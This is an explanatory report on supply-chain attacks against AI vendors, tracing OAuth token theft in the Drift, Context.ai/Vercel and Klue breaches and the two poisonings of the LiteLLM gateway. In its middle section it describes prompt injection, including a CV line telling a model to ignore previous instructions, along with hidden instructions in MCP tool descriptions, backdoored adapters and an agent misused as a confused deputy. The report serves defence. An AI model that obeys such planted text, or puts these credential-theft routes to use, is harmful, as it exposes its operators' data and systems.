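# Supply-chain attacks on AI systems and the risk customers inherit when an AI vendor is breached

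## What is an AI supply chain, and what does a customer inherit from it?

An AI supply chain is the set of outside companies, software, data and computers that an AI product depends on. The supply chain for ordinary software is mostly other people's code. For AI, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds pre-trained models, training datasets, the pipelines that adapt a model to a particular use, prompt templates and the frameworks that connect them. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a supplier's customers by compromising the supplier or something it makes.

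An AI vendor is any outside party that supplies a customer with an AI model, application, software component, training data or integration. Inherited risk is how likely a compromise that begins at a vendor is to harm a customer, and how severely.

Supply-chain breaches are common well beyond AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), its yearly study of data breaches, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon's announcement of the study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up 60% from the year before. That figure includes vendors of every sort, payroll firms as well as AI companies, so it doesn't show how large the AI share is.

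### One request, from the desk to the model and back

A sales manager at Calder Kitchens, a fictional wholesaler of restaurant equipment, asks the company's AI assistant to find out why a hotel chain is unhappy and draft an apology.

Calder bought the assistant from an AI vendor that wrote only part of it. The vendor's developers downloaded ready-made components, called packages, from public stores called package registries, such as PyPI and npm. Packages pull in other packages, so the finished product contains code by people whom neither Calder nor the vendor could name. A build pipeline (often called CI/CD) then automatically tested, assembled and published the product. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes these pipelines as a hidden exposure point, because updates often start automatically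 and different teams or firms may maintain different stages.

The assistant now needs the hotel chain's emails and order history. It gets them through an integrator, a vendor whose product connects an AI tool to the customer's own systems. Months ago, someone at Calder clicked "allow", and the mail system issued the integrator an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Security staff call such a token a non-human identity, their term for any account, key or token used by software rather than by a person.

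Next the assistant checks a delivery date through a plugin, an add-on written by another firm. It is now acting as an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with tools. Many plugins for agents are MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that an MCP server declares each tool's inputs and outputs but not what else the server can do. The assistant may also load an agent skill, a package of written instructions, and often scripts, for a kind of task such as answering complaints.

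All the text the assistant has gathered then goes to an AI gateway, software that routes a company's requests to several model providers. The gateway holds an API key for each provider, a secret string that identifies a program to a service and lets it use that service. A model provider trains or serves AI models, and different companies often do the training and the serving. Fireworks AI, for example, serves models that other firms build into their products. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and has kept some of its development machines with an outside cloud provider. So the hotel chain's complaint may end up on a computer several contracts away from Calder.

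The supply chain also includes the data supplier, which collected or labelled the model's training data long before the manager typed anything. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) examines a similar case, an assistant that summarises meetings, and lists training data among the assistant's components, along with the sources it looks things up in and the standing instructions its makers wrote.

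The draft apology takes a few seconds to produce and depends on an application maker, many package authors, a registry, an integrator, a plugin author, a gateway, a model provider, a cloud host and a data supplier. Calder probably has contracts with two or three of them. In the survey by Plexal and the Oxford centre, 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people answered, so the percentage is weak evidence, but the researchers' explanation, that a bought-in service hides the layers beneath it, is sound.

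There are several official breakdowns of those layers. Plexal and GCSCC list five: hardware, computing infrastructure, the "AI core" of data, algorithm and model, deployment, and the integrations and interfaces that people use. Cyber security agencies from eight countries use six categories in their joint guidance of March 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Both group components by type, which suits somebody building an AI system, but a customer has more use for a breakdown of the ways a problem at a vendor could reach them.

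### Four routes from vendor to customer

An AI vendor can expose a customer to harm in four ways: it holds the customer's data; it holds credentials to the customer's systems; it delivers code, models or instructions that the customer runs; and its service can stop. The first three match categories that Verizon uses for vendors of all kinds, as summarised in Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). Breaches now routinely involve two of these three at once.

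One recent case involved all three. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. Later that month, attackers got into its development machines through its cloud provider. Three well-known companies have since traced their own incidents to Fireworks, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares their accounts.

The data that Notion, an online workspace, lost included transcripts of some of its users' AI chats, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An attacker who steals data from a vendor never has to touch the customer's systems, so the customer has no intrusion to detect, and changing passwords afterwards doesn't bring the data back. Notion's users were one step further removed, because their conversations were lost by their vendor's vendor.

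Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks and given the vendor a valid login. The attacker used that login to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Such attacks are usually hard to detect because a stolen credential still works, so the attacker looks like the vendor. Attackers had earlier used OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a sales application, to copy customers' data out of Salesforce. How much an attacker can take depends on the customer's access controls, the rules and mechanisms that limit who or what may use a system and for which actions.

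The chain was longer at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key that opened a store of traces, the records of what coding agents had done. Some traces contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension in the cache of the marketplace where Cursor's users get add-ons. A breach that began with a vendor's credentials had put altered code within reach of Cursor's own customers.

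Code is a particularly efficient route because updates spread automatically, often without manual review, through channels the customer already trusts, as *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes. Attackers exploited this when they poisoned the code behind LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. In AI systems, what the attacker delivers need not look like a program. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of an adapter, a small file that adjusts a model. A malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour without altering the model's own files. It could also carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

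Calder also inherits the risk of an outage. If the assistant only drafts apologies, staff can write them for a day, but if it also takes orders, Calder stops selling. Outages can happen without an attack, but attacks also cause them. Sometimes the customer's response to an attack causes the outage, because the quickest protection against a vendor's stolen credentials is to cut the vendor off, which also stops the service.

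### Where AI products differ from ordinary software

A payroll firm also holds data and credentials, and a maker of accounting software also ships code, so it is fair to ask whether AI vendors pose a different risk. The security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom partly agree that they do not in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They write that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should manage them within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

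Still, some vendors hold more data than others. A payroll firm holds payroll data, while an AI assistant becomes more useful with every mailbox, folder and database it can read, so customers keep connecting more. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies observe that AI systems commonly collect and retain large amounts of data, for training or as context for answers, and that pooling this data makes the systems attractive targets.

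The same pressure applies to connected accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool can't make payments, but the agent can, so the attacker can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like normal activity by a trusted agent. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Each step in the scenario is ordinary, and a review of the minor tool alone would have rated it low-risk.

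Language models differ in kind from older software in how they handle text. Older software can keep data and instructions apart. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's name in a form that it will never run as a command, whatever the name contains, and this largely ended a once-common attack called SQL injection. In December 2025, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation, because a model receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. This is called prompt injection, and David C thinks it may never be fully fixed.

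An attack on an AI supply chain can be written in ordinary language. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that extracts sensitive data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions, which the agent reads to decide which tool to use. A customer that carefully checks every program it installs could still miss those instructions.

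### Thirty vendors at 3% each

Suppose Calder has 30 AI vendors and each has a 3% chance of a breach in any given year. The 3% is invented for illustration and isn't an estimate for any real vendor. Suppose also that the breaches are independent, so that one vendor's bad year makes another's no more likely. Each vendor then has a 97% chance of getting through the year, and the chance that all thirty do is 0.97 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 40%. Hence:

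chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

If each vendor has a 3% chance of being breached and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 vendors is breached is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. With 23 vendors, it passes 50%.

Neither figure is the chance that Calder suffers harm, because some vendors hold almost nothing of Calder's, and a breach at one of them would take only an afternoon to deal with. Cutting the list from thirty vendors to ten also doesn't help much if those ten take over all the data and logins of the other twenty. The list of thirty is probably incomplete too, since it omits shadow AI, the tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

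The weakest assumption in the sum is that the vendors' risks are independent. Vendors share model providers, cloud hosts, gateways and packages, and a fault in any of these affects every vendor that relies on it. In October 2026, one breach at Fireworks affected both Notion and Cursor. If Calder uses both, its list has a separate entry for each, but Fireworks might not have been on the list.

In a variant of the example, each vendor's total risk is still 3%, but one percentage point of it comes from a single model host that all thirty use, whose breach would reach every one of them. The other two points come from the vendors' own separate failings. The average number of breached vendors stays at 0.9 a year. The chance of at least one breach falls from 60% to about 46%, because more of the breaches now fall in the same year. But the chance that five or more vendors are breached in one year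 rises from about 0.2% to just over 1%, and in nearly all of those cases all thirty are breached at once.

So for a given risk per vendor, the 60% figure overstates how often Calder will have any trouble and badly understates how often it will have trouble with many vendors at once. The second error is more serious, because a security team that can replace one vendor's keys in a day can't do it for thirty on the same day, and the backup vendor may be out of action for the same reason as the main one. Calder also can't work out its real exposure from its own contracts, because the shared parts are mostly found among its vendors' suppliers.

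## How does a token stolen from an AI vendor open its customers' systems?

Months ago, an employee at Calder Kitchens clicked "allow" and gave the company's integrator ongoing access to its email. A thief who copies the token for that access from the integrator's servers can read the email too, without attacking Calder.

### What the click sets up

The standard behind such permissions is OAuth, and for Calder it works like this:

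1. An employee asks the integrator's app to connect to the company's mail. The browser opens the mail provider's own login page, where the employee enters a password and passes whatever second check Calder requires, such as a code from a phone.
2. The mail provider lists what the app wants to do, for instance read mail, send mail or open files. The employee approves.
3. The mail provider issues the app two tokens. The app presents the access token each time it asks for data, and that token often expires within an hour or so. The refresh token lasts far longer, and the app trades it for a new access token whenever the old one runs out.
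4. The integrator stores both tokens on its own servers, which is also how Google's version works, according to Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*. The app can then keep fetching data when the employee is asleep or on holiday.

Calder's password rules and multifactor login (the extra code from the phone) apply only at the first step, and the thief comes in after the fourth. When a request arrives, the mail provider checks that the token is genuine, still valid and covers the requested data. It doesn't ask for a password, because OAuth is designed to let apps work without one. Changing the password afterwards usually doesn't help either. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), such tokens survive password changes, and companies rarely review an app once they have authorised it.

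To use a stolen refresh token, a thief may also need the secret that identifies the vendor's app, but the vendor keeps that secret on its servers too. Narrow permissions and short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a token, but it works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

As with the Fireworks login at Uber, a thief using the stolen token looks like the vendor. The requests may come from a computer that doesn't belong to the vendor, which can reveal the theft, but only if someone is checking for that.

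A vendor with a thousand customers has tokens for all of them, often in one place, which makes it a better target than any one customer.

### Drift: from a code store to hundreds of sales databases

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to possible buyers. It connects to other services, including Salesforce, an online system where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft, which has owned Drift since February 2024, hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate the August 2025 breach. Mandiant's findings are on Salesloft's public security page, the *Trust Center*.

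The attackers began in Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where developers store code. Between March and June 2025, they downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs). They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. Then they got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host, and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connected services. In its final summary, Mandiant dated the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5.

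Mandiant found that the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular developer, to search for secrets. They also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. One of those secrets may well have opened the AWS environment, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed that or explained how the attackers first got into GitHub. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted both gaps in September 2025, and the final summary didn't address them.

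The attackers stole customers' data from August 8 until at least August 18, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each Salesforce account, then exported the records. They used a Python program to repeat this for each organisation. Afterwards they deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect Salesforce's logs.

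The attackers wanted credentials more than sales records. People asking a company for technical help often paste in a configuration file or an error message, sometimes with a working key. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that the attackers copied the data to their own servers and searched it there for readable passwords and keys. Such searches are easy to automate because, for example, the identifiers of long-term AWS keys begin with AKIA. The attackers also looked for tokens to Snowflake, a service where companies store large amounts of data.

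Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was one of the victims. The Record reported that the attackers looked around its Salesforce account on August 9 and copied data between August 12 and 17. Cloudflare then searched the same data itself and found 104 API tokens for its services. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use of any. If the attackers had used those tokens before Cloudflare replaced them, the harm could have spread to companies that had never dealt with Drift. By late August, Mandiant hadn't seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its investigations, so the second wave of break-ins that Google feared was still only a possibility.

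Salesloft issued its first alert on August 19. On August 20, it and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application, and the attacks stopped, according to Google. Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim, six days after the attackers had finished taking its data (Cloudflare, 2025).

Salesloft at first wrongly told customers that the breach affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer that relied on Salesloft's first notice would have left its other connections open for more than a week.

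The breach also interrupted service. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, though some connections had not yet been restored. Salesforce had also cut off Salesloft's separate main product as a precaution, and that connection was not restored until early September. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in that product, so a breach of Drift disrupted the work of customers who may not have bought Drift.

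Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that there were "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". This is the best-known number from the case, and it is often misreported as a count of victims. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers".

The true figure is probably well above 22, since companies had only a couple of weeks to investigate and not all of them publish what they find. It could also exceed 700, because Google gave that number when it thought only Salesforce connections were involved and, CyberScoop reported, kept it after the scope widened. Some companies are hard to classify. Elastic (2025), a search software company that used Drift, received no notice that it was a victim and found its Salesforce records untouched, but then discovered that its Drift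 Email connection had exposed one email account.

### Context.ai: a breach two companies away

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was never a Context.ai customer. But at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently allowed this.

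The breach probably started on a different employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces it to a Context.ai employee who downloaded cheats for the game Roblox in February 2026 and infected the computer with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved logins. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and keys for several developer services.

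Hudson Rock called this infection the "likely" point of origin, chiefly because its database showed no other such infection at Context.ai. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and names Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's April 19 statement doesn't mention it, so "likely" still seems right. Hudson Rock also argued that a prompt response to the infection would have prevented the whole attack. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells warnings about such infections.

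In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. But the attacker had already copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users, and Google would still accept those tokens after the shutdown. Context.ai learned of the theft only in April, partly from information that Vercel supplied.

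According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Vercel hasn't disclosed exactly how the attacker got from the Google account to the internal systems.

Customers keep API keys and database passwords in those variables. Vercel let them mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back, and the attacker appears to have got only unmarked variables. But according to Trend Micro the mark was off by default, so keys stayed readable unless a developer turned it on. Trend Micro says a project usually has 10 to 30 variables. A company with 50 projects might therefore have 500 to 1,500 of them at Vercel, many of which give access to other companies' services.

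One of those keys may have been circulating before Vercel's announcement. A customer reported on X that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked API key on April 10, nine days before the announcement, and that they had never stored the key anywhere except Vercel. If this one account is right, the key had been exposed by April 10, but that doesn't mean Vercel knew.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI to work faster, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel's systems well. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are also fast. A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, an established criminal group, offered what it said was Vercel's data. Larsen thought the seller was probably an imposter, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

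Vercel confirmed that the attacker had reached a "limited subset" of customers and later added a small number of further accounts, but it gave no figures. Its wider search also found some customer accounts with signs of an apparently unrelated compromise, and it counted these separately. Context.ai's app had hundreds of users across many organisations, but Vercel described them only as potentially affected.

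Context.ai put some of the blame on Vercel's permissive settings, while Vercel traced the incident to the breach at Context.ai. Both accounts can be true, because the attack required a stolen token and settings that gave it useful access.

This case should worry Calder most. Context.ai became, in effect, one of Vercel's vendors when a single employee tried out a presentation tool, without anyone at Vercel having to sign a contract or approve a purchase.

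### Klue: the security companies' turn

Klue, a market intelligence company, gives sales staff short briefings on competitors and connects to the systems where its customers keep their sales records. The theft did not depend on Klue's product using AI, but it shows how an attacker can collect tokens without finding where a vendor stores them.

On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The new code collected access and refresh tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). Klue hasn't said how it protected its stored tokens, but encrypting them might not have helped much, because the service needs a usable token to request data, and code inside the service can copy the token then.

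CrowdStrike couldn't determine how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token. Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, reported that the attacker had got in with a credential that Klue had stopped using long before. Klue had created it for a trial connection to another product, then abandoned the project without disabling the credential. The two accounts probably describe the same credential, though neither company has said so.

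The attacker worked quickly. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC on June 11. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 requests in 15 minutes, and more than six hours of continuous copying in some networks. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so 1,000 requests could in principle copy two million records. The attacker got fewer, because they asked for as much as possible each time and many requests failed. In some accounts, the attacker also used refresh tokens to keep access.

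Published accounts differ on who detected the breach. Both ThaiCERT and FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, credit Klue with detecting it on June 12. According to Klue's own summary, Salesforce notified the company of suspicious activity that day, an account that is more believable because it is less flattering to Klue. Klue shut down the affected service and disabled the GitHub tokens the same morning. CrowdStrike found no sign of the attacker in Klue's systems after June 12, although Datadog Security Labs dates the revocation of all customers' OAuth credentials to June 13.

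LastPass, which makes a password manager, learned of the incident on June 12. Klue sent a general alert the next day without identifying which customers had lost data. On June 16, Huntress staff received emails from someone signing as "mr bean" who claimed to have their data and gave them 48 hours to respond. A second email followed 38 minutes later because the first had the wrong contact details. Huntress linked the messages to Icarus, an extortion group active since April.

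FINRA's alert names fifteen organisations that had confirmed an impact. Besides Huntress and LastPass, they include Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats; HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws; and the security software makers Snyk, Tanium and BeyondTrust. However good their own defences were, they didn't protect the tokens held at Klue. Security companies are under more pressure than most to publish an account of such incidents, so they may be overrepresented among the confirmed victims.

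The data they lost was less sensitive than the data stolen in the Drift case. Huntress examined its data after Icarus published it on June 22 and found business contacts, price quotes and notes on possible sales, but no passwords or card details. Recorded Future also believed it had lost only business information, such as client names and email addresses. Such information can still make a fraudulent email convincing, because the sender knows which product the recipient bought and at what price.

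A second group then claimed to have taken the data from Icarus (Collins, 2026, *Unnamed hackers steal stolen data from Icarus hackers*). According to Huntress, the group named nearly 200 companies and threatened to publish information about the victims day by day. Huntress had not been able to verify any of this by June 24. If the claims are true, a promise from Icarus to keep a company's data private would have offered very little protection, even if Icarus had meant it.

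### How the three breaches compare

| | Drift, 2025 | Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attackers got by using the tokens** | Salesforce records, including secrets in support cases, and some email | An employee's Google account, then customers' environment variables | Mostly sales data from Salesforce |
| **Companies in the chain** | Salesloft, then its customers | Context.ai, then Vercel, then Vercel's customers | Klue, then its customers |
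| **Length of access** | Over five months at the vendor; at least ten days in customers' data | About two months from the likely infection to disclosure | About a day |
| **Who noticed** | Salesloft, by its own account | Context.ai saw the intrusion; the token theft emerged through Vercel | Salesforce |
| **Confirmed victims** | 22 companies by early September 2025 | Vercel and an undisclosed number of its customers | At least 15 organisations |
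| **Potentially affected** | More than 700 organisations | Hundreds of Context.ai users | Nearly 200 companies, on the thieves' unverified word |

Two of the three attacks used a developer's GitHub key, and the third probably began with an infected computer. None required the attackers to break OAuth or find a flaw in Salesforce or Google Workspace. These were ordinary security failures, and they would have harmed only the vendor if it hadn't also held its customers' tokens.

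The lengths of access are hard to compare because they are counted from different events. The Drift figure starts with the first known activity in Salesloft's GitHub account, whereas Klue's starts on the day the attacker changed its code, and nobody knows how long the attacker had already had the GitHub token. Copying the customers' data is the shorter part of the attack. The Drift attackers were inside Salesloft's systems for about four and a half months before they touched a customer's records, and during that time only Salesloft could have caught them. A Klue customer that reviewed its Salesforce logs once a week would have found the theft only after it was over.

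Warnings take longer to reach the people affected when they have to pass through more companies. In March, Context.ai told the one customer it knew was affected, but Vercel wasn't a customer, and Vercel's own customers weren't warned until April 19. Cloudflare's users also had to wait in the Drift case, because Cloudflare had to hear about the theft and search its own records before it could tell them which keys to replace.

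The affected customers mostly learned of the theft from someone else. Salesloft or Salesforce told the Drift customers, and Klue's customers heard from Klue or, in some cases, from the extortionists. Salesforce's role in the Klue case is encouraging because it could see the same odd traffic across many customers' accounts at once, while a single customer sees only its own records and an app it has already approved.

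## How does one poisoned software package reach thousands of companies?

When a software package is poisoned, customers' own computers fetch the attacker's code and run it. The Drift and Klue attackers, by contrast, had to query each customer's account and copy the records out. Attackers poisoned the AI gateway LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and October, getting in by a different route each time.

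### How a bad release spreads

To use a package, a developer adds its name to a list that comes with the program. The developer can also specify an exact version, which is called pinning. If the list gives only the name, the installer normally fetches the newest version in the registry. Many developers leave the version open so that they get fixes automatically. But anyone who can publish a new version can then choose what runs on those developers' machines.

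Most of these downloads are automatic. A build pipeline often starts each run on an empty machine and downloads its packages again, perhaps dozens of times a day. Both LiteLLM attacks began before dawn on the US west coast, at 3:39 in March and 4:40 in October, while build pipelines around the world were running as usual.

Installing a package also installs the other packages it depends on. Suppose the vendor of Calder's assistant built it on a framework for AI agents, and the framework lists LiteLLM as a dependency without specifying a version. The vendor's developers never chose LiteLLM and may not know they have it. If their pipeline runs at 11:00 UTC on March 24, the installer fetches the malicious LiteLLM along with the framework. The malware can then steal whatever keys the pipeline holds. If the pipeline packs the same files into the finished assistant, the malware may also run at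 Calder.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* of March 27 warned that other software, such as agent frameworks and MCP servers, might have pulled in the bad versions. If a security manager asked the developers that week whether they used LiteLLM, they could have answered no without knowing that other software had installed it.

LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai. That averages about 2,200 a minute. The number of users is far smaller, because one busy pipeline can account for hundreds of downloads, but a malicious version can still spread quickly.

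Pinning protects against a bad new release, and in March LiteLLM advised customers to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release that it had verified. But pinning also blocks security fixes. In late April LiteLLM disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a SQL injection flaw in the part of the gateway that checks keys. Customers who had avoided the March malware by pinning 1.82.6 were exposed to this flaw until they upgraded.

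### Why attackers want a gateway

Malware in most packages has to take whatever secrets it finds on the machine, but a gateway such as LiteLLM holds a company's API keys itself. The Mozilla.ai article describes LiteLLM as the one dependency that by definition touches every such key in an organisation. That is slightly overstated, since some teams will call a provider directly, but access to so many keys makes a gateway attractive to attackers.

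A bug in a gateway can expose keys even without an attacker. On March 18, six days before the first attack, LiteLLM reported that one of its logging functions could copy customers' API keys, in readable form, into usage logs and monitoring systems. Keys pass through the gateway with every request, so a logging mistake can put them where more people can read them.

The March malware searched infected machines for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that let programs log in to other servers. The October version also took browser data and the login files of AI programming tools, and it could extract the credentials and model settings saved in the gateway, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026).

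Stolen access to AI models is easy to use. In October, within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, attributes this finding to Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. Wiz identified the activity as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill.

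PyPI blocked the poisoned LiteLLM package less than two hours after the upload. A customer who heard the news then had under three hours to find and replace its keys before the attacker began testing the stolen ones. Many customers would have needed most of that time just to work out whether they had installed LiteLLM.

### March: the security scanner

The first attack started with Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that checks programs for known security flaws. Many companies run it automatically in their build pipelines. On March 19, a group known as TeamPCP took over an automated account at Aqua Security and published a poisoned version of Trivy, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

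The group also tampered with Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build system. Developers request a version of the add-on by its label, and whoever controls the project can move a label to different code. TeamPCP moved 75 of the 76 labels, so a developer who asked for an old, trusted version could receive the poisoned one. Requesting a fixed version, known as pinning, protects against this only if the developer pins the code's fingerprint, a string calculated from the contents that changes if they change.

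LiteLLM's pipeline ran the poisoned scanner, Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three weaknesses that made this so damaging. The pipeline hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so it accepted the new one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which let the scanner read secrets intended for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI and to the registries that hold its container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs.

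A scanner doesn't need publishing credentials, and separating the scanning and publishing steps would probably have been enough to stop the attack. But this setup was common, and many other companies that ran Trivy that week must have had a similar one.

The stolen credentials let the attackers skip LiteLLM's pipeline and upload directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malicious code was only in these packages, so a customer could have read all the source code on GitHub and found nothing wrong.

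In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, the malware was in the gateway program. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python, the language LiteLLM is written in, started on the machine for any purpose. This change made the malware far more effective, but it also led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started Python to do its work, which started another copy of the malware, which started Python again. A developer named McMahon found his computer frozen and out of memory, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Within the hour, the news had spread across developer forums.

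According to LiteLLM, PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. If the attackers had tested their work more carefully, the packages might have stayed up for days.

The poisoned releases didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM pinned the packages inside it and didn't build it from those releases. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected.

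### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline in less than a week. It replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant to investigate and Veria Labs to review its security. On March 30 it released version 1.83.0 through the new pipeline.

The October attack began with a mistake on May 27, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal copy of LiteLLM's agent platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code changes and propose them on GitHub. According to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), staff quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys that needed to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key.

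Removing a key from view doesn't disable any copies people may already have made, even though it makes the problem look solved. This key still worked four and a half months later, when an attacker used it on October 10.

Inside the agent platform, the attacker found a GitHub token that the agents needed to propose their changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. GitHub asks owners to prove their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but that check doesn't apply to this kind of token. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents with permission to propose changes and little else.

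That same evening, the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system that sent out the secrets they could read, including the GitHub tokens of two senior engineers. The jobs took about a minute, and the attacker deleted their records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, also found evidence of the jobs. Zanki (2026) described that evidence in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, published the same day as LiteLLM's own account.

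The attacker also searched LiteLLM's other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers, and on October 21 turned to the release system. The attacker first tried to get a change approved in the normal way, but failed because LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the release system at a lookalike repository containing the malicious code.

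Normally, an engineer starts each LiteLLM release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. But LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish more often, and any engineer could now approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and a second engineer's token to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

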